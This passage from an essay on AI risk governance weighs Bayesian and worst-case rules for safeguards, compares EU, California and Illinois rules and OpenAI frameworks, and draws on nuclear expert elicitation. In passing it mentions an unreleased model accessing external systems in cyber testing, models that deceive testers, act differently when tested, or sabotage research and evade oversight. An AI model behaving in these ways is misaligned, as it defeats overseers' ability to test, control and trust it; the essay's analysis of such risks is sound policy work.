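When safeguards impose only a small burden, a Bayesian using a best estimate would often make the same choice as someone using a worst-case estimate. Suppose safeguards cause a loss of 0.1 but would prevent a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous. They are then worth applying if the probability of danger is above 0.2%. The two estimates lead to different actions only if the best estimate is below 0.2% and the worst-case estimate is above it. A worst-case rule can therefore be quite ordinary when it requires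 monitoring, even if it seems extreme when it forbids a release.

Stopping work is more disruptive. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions. A pause like this makes sense only if the developer expects to learn something or install better controls in the meantime.

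These capability levels do not measure the probability that a model is misaligned, since a model can be very good at hacking without being disposed to harm anyone. In the threshold formula, greater capability mainly raises L, the loss if the model is misaligned, so it lowers the credence at which the company should hold back. Part of the rule's appeal is that a developer can follow it without estimating the probability of misalignment. But two equally capable models would receive the same safeguards even if one had repeatedly deceived its testers.

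In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training. This would make the probability of misalignment relevant again, at least for a developer whose safety case relied on its model being aligned. It would also move the decision to a stage where act-state independence fails, because further training can itself make a model misaligned. The developer would have to make its case about the model that further training would produce, although it could test only the current model.

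### What regulators ask for

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks. They may give each estimate as a figure, a rating in words or a position on a grid of likelihood and severity. They must also set criteria in advance for which risks are acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold back a model whose risks do not meet the criteria.

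Under the code, a developer can supply a single best estimate, as a Bayesian would, but must allow for being wrong, as a supporter of ranges would. With the 1% threshold, a fivefold margin would require an estimate below 0.2%. The reviewer's 0.5% would then be too high, so a developer would have to withhold a model that it should release according to the formula. Developers propose their own criteria, however, so a company that stands to lose less than the public could still choose too lenient a limit.

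A limit strict enough for one company may be too lenient for a whole market. If a thousand companies met RobotCorp's target exactly, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one suffered unacceptable harm in a given quarter would be 9.5%. A regulator could accept that chance for harms of $10 million, which society can absorb, and demand a much lower one for harms too large for society to absorb.

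OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the EU's law and with California's law on what the state calls catastrophic risks. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. Covering internal use is important because a misaligned model could sabotage research or security before any customer used it.

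Under audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315, an outside auditor can check that a developer ran the tests it promised, kept the records and followed its own rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer can confirm that a 0.5% credence that a model is misaligned is correct. This approach is close to the position that subjective estimates should not justify public rules, because it requires a company to show its reasons without imposing the state's probability on it. Its weakness is that a developer could pass an audit while faithfully applying a bad rule.

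Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, and that it will support state laws until Congress acts. A government can justify such requirements by what a model did in a test, without defending an estimate of how likely the model is to have hidden aims. But how much it demands at each level of capability still depends on how likely it thinks misalignment or misuse is.

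### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators have used experts' subjective probabilities in formal risk assessments for decades. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five nuclear power plants. The commission's analysts could not answer some questions from operating records, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail after the reactor core melted, so they trained panels of experts to express uncertainty and asked each expert for a probability distribution. They averaged the answers with equal weights and fed them into a model of how accidents develop, which gave a range for the overall risk.

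The study used credences as the Bayesian view recommends, but it kept their spread so that readers could see how much the result depended on disagreement and ignorance. It also limited what each expert had to judge, and nobody had to estimate the probability of a disaster directly. Engineers already had records for many pumps, valves and power supplies, and knew a great deal about how one failure could lead to another, so the experts' judgement filled gaps in a model that data and physics largely supported.

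A reviewer who says that an AI model has a 2% chance of being misaligned has no risk model like those used for nuclear reactors to fit her judgement into. The AI model may also behave differently when someone tests it, unlike a containment building. Reactors run for decades with few changes, so one year's experience is relevant to the next, whereas a developer may replace its best AI model within months. Nuclear analysts can also miss ways a disaster could happen, and one cause can disable several safety systems at once, but they have had far more time to find such problems.

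Developers could follow the nuclear method more easily for the controls around a model than for the model's aims. RobotCorp could measure how often its checks catch planted sabotage and how often its robots' physical limits fail, then ask experts only about what it couldn't measure, such as how much subtler real sabotage might be than planted sabotage. Each expert could give a range, and the company could calculate which judgements affected the result most. It could also show the result for several values of *s*, from the reviewer's 2% up to 100%, so that decision-makers could see whether their choice depended on what they believed about the agent.
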